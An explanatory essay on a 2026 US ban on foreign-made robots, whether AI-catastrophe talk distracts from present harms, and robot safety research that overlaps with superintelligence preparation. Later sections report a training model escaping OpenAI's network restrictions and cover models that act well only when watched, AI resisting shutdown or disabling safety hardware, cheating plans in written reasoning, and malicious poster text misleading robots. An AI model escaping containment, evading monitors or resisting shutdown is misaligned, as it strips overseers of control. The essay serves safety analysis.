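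According to the law firm Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026), the ban covers humanoids, four-legged robots, warehouse vehicles and household robots that weigh more than 4.4 pounds (two kilograms). It exempts fixed industrial robots. Most of the robots in Layne's study of American workplace deaths were fixed in place, so the ban is not aimed at preventing crushing injuries.

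To avoid the ban, a robot must be made in the United States, and American parts must account for more than 65% of the cost of its components. The threshold rises to 75% in 2029. A robot with $20,000 of parts, $14,000 of them American, would therefore pass in 2028 but fail in 2029. The official definition of a robot mentions the AI model that controls it, but foreign software does not make a robot fail the test. The Department of War asks where the software came from only when a company applies for an exemption.

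Applicants for exemptions must also promise to move production to the United States and give figures for hiring, factory space and investment, which makes the ban partly an industrial policy. Reuters' *Trump administration bans Chinese humanoid robots* (2026) describes bringing manufacturing back to the United States as one of the ban's aims. By late October, according to Steptoe's *FCC Announces Further Covered List Conditional Approvals* (2026), the government had exempted a Californian company's floor cleaner and a South Korean company's entire range of guided vehicles, among others.

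| Rule | Main dangers addressed | Treatment of the AI in control |
|---|---|---|
| EU Machinery Regulation | Crushing, trapping, tipping over, tampering | Limits on machines that learn, and outside checks when a learning system performs a safety function |
| Draft ISO 25785-1 | Falls and loss of balance | Covers how the robot stays upright, not which tasks it chooses |
| US import ban | Spying, hijacking, dependence on foreign suppliers | No test of behaviour |

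The ban could do a little to reduce the risk of an AI takeover, because robots that a foreign spy cannot hijack would also be harder for a hostile AI to hijack. But the test is based on where a robot comes from, so it can block a well secured Japanese robot and allow a badly secured American one. According to an FCC fact sheet (2026), the ban also does not cover robots that people already own, new sales of models the FCC has already approved, or anything the federal government buys. Because federal purchases are exempt, the ban does nothing to stop a president or general from building a robot force that obeys only him.

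Earlier rules would have prevented manufacturers of covered robots from issuing even a security patch for models already on sale. On the day of the ban, the FCC suspended those rules until at least January 2029 for updates that reduce harm to consumers. That was sensible, but the ban does not require manufacturers to check how an update changes a robot's behaviour around people.

Researchers may also find it harder to study robot safety. Reuters, citing Nvidia, reports that Unitree's biggest customers are American universities and research institutions. Robey and his colleagues, for example, used one of its four-legged robots in their tests. Laboratories can still buy Unitree's approved models, but its newer ones, whose dangers researchers most need to understand, will need an exemption.

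### Attention, money and people

The ban shows that robots can compete for a government's attention, but critics more often argue that talk of future AI distracts from present harms such as bias. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already poses risks. The accusation is hard to judge until someone specifies which resource is supposed to be scarce.

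Viktoriya Krakovna's *Is There a Trade-off Between Immediate and Longer-term AI Safety Efforts?* (2018) considers media attention, funding and talent. Krakovna, who works on long-term AI safety, thought media attention had mostly harmed her field by producing alarmist stories in the style of the *Terminator* films. She would have been happy for journalists to stop writing about superintelligence and devote all that coverage to current problems.

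She saw little competition for money between work on advanced AI and work on algorithmic bias. Much of the funding for advanced AI work came from donors with a particular interest in it, who would probably not have paid for work on bias instead. She described the two budgets as separate and growing. She also thought few researchers had moved from studying present harms to studying superintelligence, partly because people who care most about social justice and people who care most about the distant future tend to choose different work.

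Her argument about money is weaker for robots. The Physical AI Safety Institute's seed grant came from within the AI safety community, and Alt and colleagues thank members of the same community for comments on their proposal. A robot laboratory and a project on controlling superintelligence may well compete for the same donor's money. But manufacturers, insurers and standards bodies have their own budgets for preventing falls and collisions, so that work need not take money from research on superintelligence.

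Krakovna's list also leaves out the limits on government time and staff. A parliamentary committee that spends the spring on humanoid imports has less time for AI companies, and a new government institute can hire only so many inspectors. However, a law that created a competent inspectorate for robots might make it easier to inspect AI laboratories later.

### Experiments on public concern

Part of the accusation can be tested. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online survey experiments with a total of 10,800 people, none of whom took part twice. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

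Three groups of participants each read five headlines with short introductions. One group read only about catastrophic risks, another about immediate harms, and the third about the benefits of AI. A control group read no headlines. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the results. After the reading, they asked participants how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how serious the impact would be.

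The headlines about catastrophe raised people's rating of AI's ability to cause one by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. But people in every group of the third experiment rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones. They rated the impact of the two about equally, if either were to happen.

The results for distraction were mixed. In the first experiment, headlines about catastrophe slightly increased the belief that AI could cause immediate harm. In the second, they lowered the perceived impact of immediate harms by 0.42 on a ten-point scale, which just missed statistical significance after adjustment for the many hypotheses tested (P = 0.051). The third and largest experiment found a small increase of 0.11, which could easily be due to chance.

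A rough calculation from that published result gives a plausible range from a fall of about 0.2 to a rise of about 0.4. The third experiment is therefore good evidence against a drop as large as the one in the second, but a smaller drop is still possible. It might also matter that people in the second experiment rated one statement of each kind, while those in the third rated them all.

*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* cites the study as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes and Gilardi, who ran the study, report more cautiously that they found no consistent evidence of distraction. Their participants could rate every danger highly, but a funder with a fixed budget cannot prioritize them all. The study measured opinions after people had read a handful of headlines. It did not follow them for months or examine how parliaments and donors spend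 money. It also did not compare superintelligence with robot injuries, because the immediate risks it covered were problems such as bias, misinformation and job losses.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), most of whom work for advocacy or campaign organisations, argue that messages about extinction have not produced lasting public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death. They found that concern rises more when messages deal with closer harms, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health.

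Campaigners for rules on superintelligence would make better use of public interest in robots by calling for independent inspectors with authority over both robots and AI companies than by showing frightening robot videos. If people support rules because they saw a robot kick, the result could be a law that covers only that kind of danger and does nothing about automated AI research.

### Which robot work also prepares for superintelligence

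In their proposal for a research programme on safe physical AI, Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson argued that safety researchers have built most of their methods for systems that read and write language. A robot takes in images, sounds and touch, and produces movements. In real-world trials, researchers have misled robots by putting malicious text on posters and bags. This kept working as the lighting, distance and viewing angle changed, so a robot maker cannot rely on a text filter to catch it.

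Some people would leave robots until later because a superintelligent AI could solve robotics anyway. Alt and colleagues reply that robotics is a collection of many abilities, which AI will acquire over a period of training and real-world use, and that people can shape the machines during that period. The reply is reasonable if the period lasts years, but there might be very little time in Davidson and colleagues' rapid scenario.

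Their programme overlaps with preparation for superintelligence more in some areas, such as reliable shutdown, than in others. After a model in training got past OpenAI's network restrictions in September 2026, the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. It has since built a system that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家. The system is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a research team forgets to include an off switch.

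The means of stopping a robot must also be independent of the software that people are trying to stop. But a robot can walk about 50 metres in 35 seconds, and one carrying a patient downstairs must not go limp. Many robots are also sometimes out of network range, and a permanent connection would make them easier to stop but would give hackers a way in. A robot with good hands might disable its own safety hardware. Research on AI that resists being switched off would therefore help with the safety of both robots and superintelligence, while research on how to put a patient down safely would help only with robots.

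A way to catch models that behave well only under observation would also be valuable for both robots and superintelligence. Language models can sometimes tell that they are being tested, and Alt and colleagues expect robot models to learn to recognise a simulated kitchen as a test. Other testing tools, such as realistic kitchens and crash-test dummies, would be of little use to someone studying an AI that never leaves a data centre. Alt and colleagues also accept that better tests could help companies build more capable robots, and they suggest publishing selectively to limit this.

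Security may offer the most immediate benefit for both. Many robots run on Linux, so repairing the flaws that GPT-6 Cyber found would protect robots and the servers where companies train AI. Signed software updates, which let a robot reject code that did not come from its maker, would make it harder for spies, criminals or a rogue AI to hijack a fleet. They would not stop an attack by the maker's own AI, so manufacturers would also need to have more than one person approve each update before release.

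Some monitoring methods don't carry over well between software agents and robots. OpenAI relies partly on reading a model's written reasoning, where an agent may reveal that it plans to cheat. A robot's planning model might leave a similar record, but the model that moves its fingers may produce only motor commands, so robot makers would need another way to detect a hand squeezing too hard. Conversely, a method for checking whether an AI had secretly weakened the design of its successor would do little to make today's household robots safer, but the world would need it even if nobody ever built a humanoid.

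OpenAI's natural first step on robots would be to add the control of robot fleets to its list of dangers that it cannot yet measure, and to pay for outside tests on real machines. It could do this without setting a threshold before anyone knows how to measure it. The tests should cover a model both as OpenAI releases it and after a robot maker has retrained it to produce movements.
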